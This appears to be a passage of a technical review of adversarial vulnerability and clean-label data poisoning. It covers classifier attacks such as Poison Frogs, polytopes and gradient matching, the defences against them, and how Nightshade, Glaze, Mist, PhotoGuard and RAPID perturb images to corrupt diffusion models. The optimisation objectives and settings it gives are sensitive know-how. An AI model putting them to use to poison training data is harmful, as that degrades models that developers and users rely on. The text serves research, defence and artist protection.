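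This makes it doubtful that an autoencoder would learn the same faint patterns as a classifier. The autoencoder could still be vulnerable, since Li and colleagues also found that models trained without labels were largely vulnerable even when they learned only from robust features.

A mathematical example from Ilyas and colleagues applies here better than their experiment does. They model each class as a bell-shaped cloud of data with centre μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The model learns the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), so a small change in pixels can produce a large change in learned distance if the data hardly vary in that direction. The toy block with scattered weights works the same way, because plain blocks never vary along its pattern. This mismatch between pixel distance and learned distance could occur in an encoder trained without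 labels.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe the opposite fault, in which networks ignore differences that matter to people. They built a classifier that can run in reverse to recover a picture exactly from its full set of internal values. They combined the values that decide one picture's label with the remaining values from another picture, then ran the classifier in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

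Jacobsen and colleagues observe that a single altered picture can show both faults, depending on which picture we compare it with. If we perturb a dog photograph until its latent equals a cat picture's, comparing the result with the original dog shows that the encoder is too sensitive, because a small visible change moved the latent a long way. The encoder is also too invariant, because the altered dog and the cat have the same latent even though they look very different.

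They attribute the invariance to cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to choose the label but not for using the rest. This explanation doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which has to keep whatever the decoder needs, but compression makes any encoder invariant to some changes. Since Stable Diffusion's J has 770,048 more columns than rows, there are at least that many independent directions in which a very small pixel change leaves the latent practically unchanged. Good training can steer this loss of information towards details that people don't notice, but can't eliminate it.

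Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes may also make it miss important ones. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their answer when a change to the picture altered the correct label.

Another explanation relies on geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres of different sizes in a high-dimensional space. They proved a bound relating any model's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. On this task, most points must lie close to an error even when errors are rare, so a model that makes ordinary mistakes is also vulnerable to small attacks.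 An encoder's outputs aren't right or wrong, so the bound can't be applied until someone defines which latents count as errors.

The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation either. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers of the same design, some trained normally and some trained on deliberately perturbed pictures. With the normally trained classifiers, a small change to a picture was enough to match an unrelated picture's last-hidden-layer features, as Sabour and colleagues had found. With the classifiers trained on perturbed pictures, they couldn't get a close match until the allowed change was much larger than the perturbations used in training. The pictures had the same number of pixels in both cases, so the difference came from training.

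More recent work looks at superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes few problems when only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps with one target feature then add up, much as the pixel changes do in the toy example.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. These networks are closer to an autoencoder than the classifiers in the other experiments are. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except in one arrangement where features share a direction in opposite pairs. Training on perturbed inputs reduced both superposition and vulnerability. However,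 the attack only had to spoil the reconstruction, which is easier than moving it to a chosen anchor. Their only evidence from a full-sized network was indirect and came from ResNet18, an image classifier. They could not change its superposition directly, so they could not estimate how much of its vulnerability superposition explains.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the best attack on a small linear classifier with a bottleneck. The best perturbation of a given L2 size is proportional to Wᵀv, where W is the matrix of weights leading into the bottleneck and v is the direction from one class to another. Perturbations found by an ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network W is the Jacobian, so the same formula gives a poisoner's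 best first step if v points from the dog's latent to the cat's. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in larger image classifiers, after adding bottlenecks to most of them. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Superposition seems likely in an encoder that compresses its input 48 to 1, but neither team examined an encoder from an image generator.

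For a class such as "cat", *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of images that a trained network confidently accepts with the natural images that people would call cats. The network's set has orders of magnitude more dimensions, both in ordinary image classifiers and in CLIP. A set that extends in so many directions can pass very close to a picture of something else. An autoencoder doesn't classify images, so the comparable set is all the pictures whose latents lie near that of a particular cat picture. Compression guarantees that this set has a huge number of dimensions. Whether it comes within a few pixel levels of a given dog photograph depends on the size and arrangement of the entries in J, which training can change.

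## Clean labels and feature collisions in image classifiers

An image whose features match those of an unrelated image does harm only when someone trains a model on it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used such matches to attack image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, five years before Nightshade, and named the method clean-label poisoning.

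### What makes a label clean

A clean-label poison is a training example whose label a person would judge correct after looking at the picture. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) applies nearly the same test to a whole attack, requiring every example the attacker adds to look correctly labelled to a human. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, instead defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels.

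The definitions usually agree, because an attacker who can't choose labels relies on someone else to label the picture by how it looks. They can disagree on pictures from the web, where the same person often supplies both picture and caption. A Nightshade user who posts a perturbed dog photograph captioned "dog" passes the appearance test but fails NIST's, because the user chose the caption. Appearance is the more useful test for generators, since the question is whether a picture with an accurate caption can still damage the model.

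In dirty-label poisoning, the label is visibly wrong. An attacker might add a cat picture labelled "dog", which takes no perturbation but is easy to catch. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned and mostly mislabelled. The 300 images that fitted their labels worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would have included fewer than one on average. Clean-label poisons are much harder to spot by inspection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels but true labels.

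A backdoor attack can use correct or incorrect labels. The attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner, and has to add the trigger again when using the model. Triggers work poorly with clean labels. When Turner and colleagues put one only on correctly labelled images, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one class, even at a poisoning rate of 25%. The model could already classify the images from their ordinary content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. They solved this by first making the images harder to classify. *Checkerboard* (2026) also describes image content competing with the trigger. It computes its trigger from a formula, without any training, and reports better results than earlier small-perturbation attacks. Nightshade doesn't need such a trigger, because its effect appears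 when an ordinary user enters a prompt containing a poisoned concept, such as "dog".

With adversarial examples, which NIST calls evasion attacks, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In Poison Frogs, the attacker alters training pictures and does not change the picture that the model later gets wrong. The perturbation can be the same in both attacks, because a classifier that had never trained on a poisoned frog would probably label that frog a plane.

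Some poisons are hard to classify as clean-label or not. In part of their work, Shafahi and colleagues watermarked each poison with a faint copy of the picture they wanted misclassified. On tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, they found the watermark often hard to recognise at 30% opacity and noticeable at 50%. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) treat watermarking as separate from clean-label poisoning. That seems too strict. The watermark makes the poison less stealthy, but a frog under a faint image of a plane is still a frog, and most people would label it as one.

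Other poisons fail the test even though their creators called them clean. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-created several attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which shows a picture of a cat that the Poison Frogs method made unrecognisable. The method penalises large changes but sets no firm limit on them.

An attacker can also choose a true label for its effect. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a plane to the background of a frog picture, or adding Bob to group photographs that already show Alice. The labels "frog" and "Alice" remain correct, so these images are clean-label poisons regardless of the attacker's motive. However, they work partly through visible content, so their success would be weak evidence about feature-space proximity.

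### One poison and a frozen extractor

The Poison Frogs attacker starts with two pictures. The target t is a test picture that the attacker wants misclassified, such as a particular fish. The base b comes from the class that the attacker wants the target mistaken for, such as dogs. The poison must have features close to the target's but look like the base, so that a labeller will call it a dog. The target plays the same role as the anchor image in Nightshade.

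Let f(x) be the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Writing each requirement as a squared distance and adding them gives the poison

p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where β sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a closer match. If β is 0, the fish picture itself is a perfect solution, but it would need a false label. If β is very large, the search never leaves the dog picture. Useful poisons lie between these extremes.

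The program alternates two steps. It first moves the picture a short distance, set by a step size λ, in the direction that reduces the feature distance, which gives x̂. It then pulls the result back towards the base:

x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The new picture is a weighted average of x̂ and the base. If λβ were 0.25, it would be 80% x̂ and 20% base. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the program stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the feature distance fell below 3, which was the smallest distance between any two training images.

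The victim then takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes every layer except the last, and trains that layer on images of dogs and fish, including the poison. This is a common form of transfer learning. The last layer computes a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. A positive score means dog and a negative one means fish. The decision boundary is the set of features for which the score is zero.

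At first, the poison and the target both lie on the fish side. Since the poison's label is "dog", training turns the boundary until s(p) is positive. The target's score differs from the poison's by at most ‖w‖ · ‖f(t) − f(p)‖, so the target must also come out as a dog if

‖f(t) − f(p)‖ < s(p) / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the poison's distance from the new boundary. Nothing pushes the target back, because it isn't in the training data.

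Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large image classifier, with 900 training pictures of each animal. They targeted each of 1,099 test pictures, adding a single poison each time. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data. Accuracy on the test pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded every time when they changed each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255.

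The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit the poison regardless of the other pictures, and the team says that such a rate is not generally possible. Han and colleagues got much lower rates in 2026. They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier in a transfer-learning setting on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and the attacker knew the pretrained extractor. Even with 500 poisons per attack, feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials when pixel values could change by up to 8, and in 35% when they could change by up to 22.

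### When the whole network trains

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack on a scaled-down AlexNet and trained every layer. They started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-10 and added one poisoned frog image to the training set, with features that matched those of a plane.

The attack failed. Retraining hardly moved the decision boundary, but it changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog lay among the frogs again in feature space, while the plane stayed among the planes. The collision had depended on a flaw in those layers, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired that flaw.

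To keep the poison and the target together in feature space, the team used about 50 poisons made from different frogs or dogs, each with a 30% watermark of the target, so that training would have to separate the target from all of them at once. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks caused the network to classify a bird as a dog. When the poisons were frogs and the targets were planes, attacks succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen targets and 70% of the 50 planes that the network had been least sure of. When these attacks worked, retraining still left the boundary in place, but it moved the target's features into the poisons' class.

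In a demonstration on one plane, the attack failed without the watermark, without the search for matching features, or when all the poisons were made from the same frog. The watermark puts visible pieces of the target into the training data, so the 60% success rate doesn't measure the effect of hidden feature matches alone.

Ordinary training choices weaken the attack further. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' version of this experiment, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials under conditions close to the original, but in 51% when the trainer randomly cropped and flipped the pictures, a practice called data augmentation.

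### What this implies for generators

None of these experiments involved an image generator, so any conclusion about generators is an inference. A latent diffusion model with a frozen encoder resembles the dog-and-fish experiment. The denoiser, like the retrained last layer, can't change the features it receives, so training it can't undo a collision. The poisoner therefore shouldn't need a watermark to preserve the collision.

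If the match were perfect (r = 0), the denoiser would receive the same input as it would from the cat picture captioned "dog", so the clean-label poison would have the same effect as a dirty-label one. If the match is imperfect, the denoiser could learn to tell the poisoned latents from real cats, and the analogy alone doesn't show how much damage would remain.

The analogy also depends on the encoder staying frozen. If developers tuned the encoder together with the denoiser on poisoned data, training might undo the collision, as it did in AlexNet.

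The attacks also have different goals. Poison Frogs changes the label a classifier gives one chosen picture and leaves nearly all its other classifications unchanged. Someone poisoning a generator wants to change what a word such as "dog" produces, which depends on all the latents paired with that word, including those of clean dog pictures. A single poison can shift a classifier's boundary around one point, but it would almost certainly be too little to change what a generator produces for "dog".

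### Surrounding the target

A feature collision has to match every entry of the target's feature vector, which can have hundreds or thousands of entries. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that the search often matches so many entries by making the target visible in the poison image. When they altered pictures of hooks to match a fish, one result showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish. Collisions also often fail when the attacker doesn't have the victim's feature extractor.

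Their alternative uses several poisons and requires only that the target's features be a mixture of theirs:

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and c₁ + … + c_k = 1

The possible mixtures of two poisons form the line segment between them, and those of three form a triangle. In general, the mixtures fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are poisons.

It is enough for the target to lie inside the poisons' polytope because a linear classifier's score for a mixture of points is the same mixture of their individual scores. If the classifier labels every poison as a ship, it must also label a target inside the polytope as a ship, even if the target is far from each poison. Zhu and colleagues also prove that when the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons as ships and the target as something else.

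In practice, the program minimises the distance between the target and the nearest mixture, averaged over many substitute networks the attacker has trained. In the main test, Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ships into a 500-picture training set and tried to get 50 frogs, one at a time, classified as ships. With frozen feature extractors, collisions succeeded at most half the time on every victim network, while polytopes approached or exceeded 50% on most. When all layers were trained, matching only the last hidden layer almost never worked. Surrounding the target at several layers succeeded more than 60% of the time on the designs the attacker had used as substitutes, but the poisons transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose structure differed more.

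These poisons were fairly easy to notice. Zhu and colleagues allowed pixel values to change by up to 25.5 out of 255, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a plane that the method made extremely noisy. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, data augmentation cut the method's success rate from 88% to 19%. Bullseye polytope, a later variant, places the target near the centre of the poisons, which leaves more room for error. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of Han and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 trials, compared with at most 35% for feature collisions.

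A poison therefore doesn't have to be near the target in feature space to change the target's label. However, the guarantee applies only to linear classifiers. A denoiser isn't linear, so the guarantee would not cover surrounding a cat's latent with dog latents.

### Poisoning without collisions

Other attacks drop the geometry and aim directly at what training will do. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, state the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another:

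minimise L_adv(t; θ*) over the poisons X_p, where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ)

The victim gets the weights θ* by training on the clean pictures X_c together with the poisons. L_adv is low when a network with those weights gives the target the attacker's label. Solving this exactly would mean working through a whole training run for every small adjustment to the poisons. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps ahead and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. It also repeatedly restarts those networks from random weights, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights.

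MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and classes, when Huang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Poisons made by feature collision had a 0% success rate in the same setting. The team also plotted the features of a network that they had successfully attacked through fine-tuning. MetaPoison's images had not collided with the target and did not lie among the target's class. The poisons also don't have to come from the class the attacker wants the target to join. For instance, altered pictures of birds could stop a classifier from recognising another bird.

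Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew*, is cheaper. A network learns by moving its weights along a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces its error. An attacker who could add the target with a false label would produce a gradient that teaches the wrong answer. Since clean-label poisoning rules that out, the attacker perturbs correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

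B = 1 − cos(∇_θ L(t, y_adv), Σ_i ∇_θ L(x_i + δ_i, y_i))

Here L is the training error, y_adv is the false label and y_i is the true label of picture x_i. B is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's and the training steps are small enough, each step also reduces the error on the false label. The attacker computes B for only one set of weights, so alignment isn't guaranteed throughout a real training run. In the ResNet-18 they tracked, the alignment stayed positive on average.

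They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, again training from scratch with 1% poison:

| Method | Small 6-layer network (pixel change up to 32) | ResNet-18 (pixel change up to 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Collisions can thus survive training from scratch in a small network when the attacker may change pixels a lot, but they almost disappear in a deeper network with a tighter limit on pixel changes. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Altering 0.05% of these images by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value poisoned a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases, and making the poisons took less than four GPU hours.

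Data augmentation is less effective against poisoning if the attacker accounts for it. In one CIFAR-10 test, augmentation cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker applied random crops and flips while making the poisons.

The gradient-matching poisons were spread through feature space much as clean pictures were, so proximity to the target is one way to poison classifiers with clean labels but isn't required. A poisoner of generators could in principle also optimise the training outcome directly, though these classifier results don't show whether that would be practical.

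### Removing poisons by a neighbour vote

Since checking labels doesn't expose clean-label poisons, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends looking for anomalies in features or training behaviour. The defence in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses features. For each training picture, it finds the k pictures with the closest features, and it discards the training picture if its label isn't the most common one among them. A poisoned frog picture whose features collide with a plane's has mostly plane pictures around it, so the defence discards it.

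k has to be large enough that the poisons alone can't win the vote. Peri and colleagues reason that k should exceed twice the number of poisons, but a defender doesn't know that number. They recommend setting k between one and two times the number of pictures in a class. A much larger k brings in neighbours from other classes and makes the defence discard good data. The vote also becomes unreliable when the target's class has too few pictures, so they duplicate those pictures first.

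The vote removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean pictures. Against convex polytope poisons, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean pictures. These tests included only sets of poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended network, so they probably over-represented poisons in the positions that the defence is designed to detect.

Han and colleagues also included unsuccessful attacks, and the vote found far fewer poisons. Out of 500 per attack, it removed on average between 34 and 115 collision poisons, depending on the allowed pixel change, and between 19 and 56 gradient-matching poisons. The attacks still succeeded much less often afterwards. For gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 8, the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. But the network's accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, although the vote had removed only about 205 of 50,000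 pictures. So few removals can hardly explain that drop, and the defended runs may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own defence, compares each picture with a few that an expert has already checked. Given two known poisons and 20 known clean pictures, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons in each of these CIFAR-10 tests.

The neighbour vote would be harder to use on a generator's training data because it needs a fixed set of labels, and captions don't form one. It also needs a feature space where pictures of the same class lie close together, and they may not in an autoencoder's latent space.

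## How a poisoned image for a generator is made

Nightshade's method begins as a dirty-label attack and hides the false label only in its last step. To make a generator draw cats (the destination concept, A) for "dog" (the poisoned concept, C), the attacker starts with ordinary captioned dog pictures, a copy of an open generator and a choice of A. Shan and colleagues say A should be unrelated in meaning to C, but they apply the rule loosely, since their running example is dog and cat. In their experiments, they picked A at random from the same list of objects or art styles as C.

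### Captions, anchors and perturbed photographs

The program first chooses captions that are mostly about dogs. It passes each caption and the word "dog" through the generator's text encoder, then ranks the captions by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for "dog". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. "A photo of a dog" would presumably rank above a long caption about a beach holiday that mentions a dog. The program then draws as many captions as it needs at random from the top 5,000, so that a defender can't recover the same set by rerunning the ranking.

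Shan and colleagues keep the best 5,000 captions, but they also give 5,000 as the size of the starting collection, so this step would exclude none of them. Perhaps they ranked a larger collection first.

The program gets anchor images by prompting the generator for "a photo of cat" until it has one image for each planned poison. Because these images are the model's own output for "cat", they should be more typical and more alike than cat photographs from the web. For an art style, the prompt asks for a painting in that style.

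The program next takes the photograph that came with each dog caption and matches it with one anchor. It perturbs the photograph until its features approach the anchor's, saves the result with the original caption, and then removes the anchor from the pool so that no two poisons share one. Pairing the generated cats directly with the dog captions would be dirty-label poisoning.

### What the program minimises

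For a dog photograph x and an anchor xᵃ, the program searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered photograph and those of the anchor. F's weights stay fixed, and the program changes only δ. At each step, it calculates how changing each pixel would affect the distance, then adjusts δ to reduce the distance.

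The second term limits how visible the change may be. LPIPS(δ) is shorthand for the LPIPS score between x and x + δ, and p is the perceptual budget. The term is zero while the score is below p, and above p it equals α times the excess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.07, α is 50,000 and a perturbation scores 0.09. The penalty is then 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000, so going over the budget by this much lowers the total only if it reduces the squared feature distance by more than 1,000. The limit is therefore soft, since a large α penalizes any excess heavily but doesn't forbid it.

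Poison Frogs penalises every departure from the base picture, however small. Nightshade applies no penalty until the perturbation reaches the budget, so nothing in the search keeps the perturbation smaller than that.

The first term counts every entry in the feature array equally, so if F is Stable Diffusion's encoder, the program can lower that term by matching the anchor's background instead of the cat.

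Shan and colleagues cropped all pictures to 512×512, set p to 0.07 and ran 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method. Making one poisoned picture took an average of 94 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, so a hundred would take about 2.6 hours. In the first round of tests, the attacker's generator was a clean copy of the one under attack, the most favourable case for the attacker.

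Other teams sometimes use "Nightshade" for a variant with a different visibility limit. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) caps the largest pixel change, usually at 8 out of 255, instead of the LPIPS score. The two limits allow different perturbations, so results from one version may not hold for the other.

### Potency and concealment

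One of Shan and colleagues' two aims was to give each poisoned pair more influence, so that fewer would be needed. Clean training pairs are varied and noisy, so the weight changes they cause partly cancel out. The team wanted the poisoned pairs to change the weights consistently in one direction. The focused captions, the single destination concept and the generated anchors all serve this aim.

The other aim, which only the perturbation serves, was to get past people and automated filters that check whether a picture fits its caption. The perturbation let the team replace an obvious picture of a cat with a photograph that still looks like a dog, which they intended to poison the model just as well.

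Closeness in feature space thus lets the method disguise a cat image as a dog photograph. The disguised image must stay close to the cat anchor's features to influence training as the anchor would, because an unperturbed dog photograph captioned "dog" would be good training data. But nothing in the design suggests that the disguised image should teach a model to associate "dog" with cats better than an ordinary cat image with the same caption. Even a perfect match under the encoder that prepares the training data would only make the two images equivalent for training.

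The team's simpler dirty-label attack needs roughly ten times as many poisoned pairs as Nightshade. It pairs captions that contain "dog" but not "cat" with pictures that clearly show a cat and no dog, and it doesn't rank the captions or generate prototypical anchors. Nightshade therefore differs from it in the captions, the cat pictures and the disguise, and its advantage could come entirely from the first two. To isolate the effect of the disguise, an experimenter would have to keep the captions and anchors the same and compare the perturbed dog pictures with the unmodified anchors.

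### Which network F is

The Nightshade paper describes F only as the image feature extractor of the attacker's generator. F could be the encoder that produces the latents the denoiser trains on, or another network, such as CLIP's image encoder. If it is CLIP's, two images being close under F would be only weak evidence that the denoiser receives similar latents for them.

Shan's doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), repeats the vague wording for Nightshade but is more specific about Glaze, the group's earlier tool. It describes Glaze's extractor and decoder as often being the two halves of a variational autoencoder. In one experiment, it identifies the extractor used with Stable Diffusion as "autoencoder-KL", the name of that model's autoencoder. Another passage, however, calls the extractor a ViT, a type of transformer, with 83 million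 parameters. The parameter count matches Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but the label doesn't, since that network is mostly convolutional.

Two further details suggest that the extractor is an autoencoder rather than CLIP. Shan and colleagues mention in the Nightshade paper that such extractors learn by reconstructing images, which autoencoders do and CLIP does not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, also place Nightshade's objective in the autoencoder's latent space. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) refers less definitely to "a latent or feature space".

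Lee and colleagues provide weaker support. They retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder to resist perturbations, then fine-tuned a generator on poisoned data using either the original encoder or the hardened one. The attack succeeded easily with the original encoder but rarely with the hardened one. This shows that the damage passes through the encoder, but every training picture in a latent diffusion model does, whatever network the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

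For the Stable Diffusion models, F is very probably the generator's own encoder. DeepFloyd, which Shan and colleagues also poisoned, is a pixel-space model with no such encoder, so closeness in the victim's latent space can't explain their success there. They do not specify what F was in that case.

### Other tools that move a latent towards a target

Poisoning an image uses the same objective as Glaze, with a different target. *Glaze* (2023) describes a free application, released in March 2023, that protects an individual artist's style. The application defends against someone who downloads a generator and fine-tunes it on perhaps 20 of the artist's pictures until it can imitate them. Glaze perturbs each artwork so that the model learns a different style under the artist's name.

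Glaze chooses a target style by measuring the distance in feature space between the artist's work and each of 1,119 candidate styles, then picking one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A generator repaints the artwork in that style, keeping the subject and composition, and Glaze moves the original's features towards those of the repainted version. Shan explains that the composition should match because earlier protective tools wasted much of their perceptual budget on changing shapes and positions. A Nightshade anchor differs from the dog photograph in pose and background, so Nightshade has to use some of its perceptual budget on those differences.

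Glaze's limit on changes to an image was an LPIPS score of 0.05, slightly lower than Nightshade's. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% said they were willing to post pictures altered that much.

The Nightshade team says that Glaze assumes the artist has protected most of the pictures in the imitator's training set. But in a test where only a quarter of them were protected, artists judged that Glaze had prevented imitation in 87.2% of ratings, compared with over 93% when every picture was protected. They counted poor-quality imitations as successes for Glaze, so these figures don't show how often the model drew in the target style. The software has changed since the original experiments. According to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 has followed.

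Nightshade doesn't replace Glaze for an artist worried about imitation. Its download page (2024) advises artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

PhotoGuard, introduced by Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, protects individual photographs by making a diffusion model's edits to them look unrealistic. It offers two methods. One perturbs the photograph so that the output of the whole editing model approaches a chosen picture, such as a black one. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation because every step requires calculations through the entire diffusion model. The other method takes less computation because it uses only the encoder. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes it as moving the photograph's latent towards that of a blank picture, while Shan describes it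 as shrinking the latent's values towards zero. Neither method involves training, so Shan classes PhotoGuard as an evasion attack, not a poison.

*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) is meant to work against both imitation and editing. It combines an AdvDM-style attack on the denoiser with a "textural loss", ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖, where E is the encoder and y is a target picture. Liang and Wu named the loss after the watermark-like texture it leaves on the background. Their limit of 17/255 per pixel value is slightly above the 15/255 that Lee and colleagues call clearly visible.

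The textural loss did better than the denoiser attack against DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes the generator's weights on a few pictures. Liang and Wu measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. It was 0.88 with unprotected paintings, 0.38 with the denoiser attack and 0.26 with the textural loss. The denoiser attack did slightly better against textual inversion, which learns a new word without changing the generator's weights. Precision there was 0.02 with the denoiser attack and 0.04 with the textural loss. Liang and Wu suggest that the textural loss does well against DreamBooth partly because fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged.

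Liang and Wu also tried four target pictures with the textural loss. Precision under DreamBooth fell to 0.28 with a black target, 0.26 with a repeated "MIST" logo, 0.02 with a photograph of a sculpture and 0 with a photograph of a building. When the imitator first cropped and resized the protected pictures, the black target gave almost no protection (precision was 0.84). They conclude that high-contrast targets work best, but the sculpture, which they class as low-contrast, lowered precision more than the logo did. With only four targets tested, it is safer to conclude that the choice of target can matter a lot.

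| Tool | Goal | Target for the latent | Share of pictures protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Corrupt a word for everyone who uses the model | A generated picture of another concept | About 0.1% of a 100,000-pair update |
| Glaze | Stop imitation of one artist | The same artwork in another style | Most of a small fine-tuning set |
| Mist | Stop imitation and editing | A fixed picture, such as a repeated logo | Most of a small fine-tuning set, or the one picture someone edits |
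| PhotoGuard (encoder method) | Stop editing of one photograph | A blank picture | No training set; only the photograph itself |

Nightshade needs far more influence per picture than Glaze or Mist because its pictures have to outweigh a large body of clean data, whereas theirs make up most of what a small fine-tuning run learns from. The Nightshade paper reports that Glaze's method, used as a poison, worked about as well as the simple dirty-label attack.

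### Building the perturbation into a decoder

Wang and colleagues adapted these objectives in 2026 to protect a company instead of an artist. A competitor can send many prompts to a commercial image service and train a copy of the service's model on the results. The company could perturb each picture before sending it out, but the team found that Nightshade, Glaze or PhotoGuard added about two minutes of computing per 1024×1024 picture. RAPID avoids this delay by retraining the service's decoder so that every picture it produces already contains a perturbation.

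The older objectives did poorly in this setting. Under the same visibility limits, the mean squared change in the latent was 38 for PhotoGuard's objective, 42 for Glaze's and 63 for Nightshade's. The change reached 115 when the team dropped the target and pushed each picture's latent as far as possible from its clean version.

Let Δθ be the change to the decoder's weights. For small changes, picture i's latent moves by approximately M_iΔθ, where M_i is a table of the latent's sensitivities to the weights. A targeted objective needs M_iΔθ to be close to d_i, the step from that picture's latent to its target. Nightshade's ordinary search can find a separate perturbation for each picture, but a decoder has one Δθ for all pictures, and usually no single Δθ brings every latent close to its target. An untargeted objective only needs the latents to move far, in whatever direction is easiest.

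The untargeted version produced nearly twice the squared latent change of Nightshade's objective, but the pictures that a second autoencoder rebuilt from those latents were hardly more different from the clean ones (an LPIPS score of 0.137, against 0.134 for Nightshade's objective). Wang and colleagues so added a term that rewards visible colour differences in the rebuilt pictures, which reduced the latent change to 104 but raised the LPIPS score to 0.209. Copies trained on RAPID's output had the worst image quality in most of the team's tests. Unlike Nightshade, RAPID has no destination concept, so it makes the copy's pictures worse without steering them towards a particular concept.

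## What the diffusion model learns from poisoned pairs

Suppose a training set contains a Nightshade picture: a dog photograph with the caption "a photo of a dog" and a latent z that lies near a cat's. Predicting the noise in z_t amounts to guessing the clean latent, and the mixing rule gives the guess ẑ:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

Putting this into the loss gives

‖ε_θ − ε‖² = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖ẑ − z‖²

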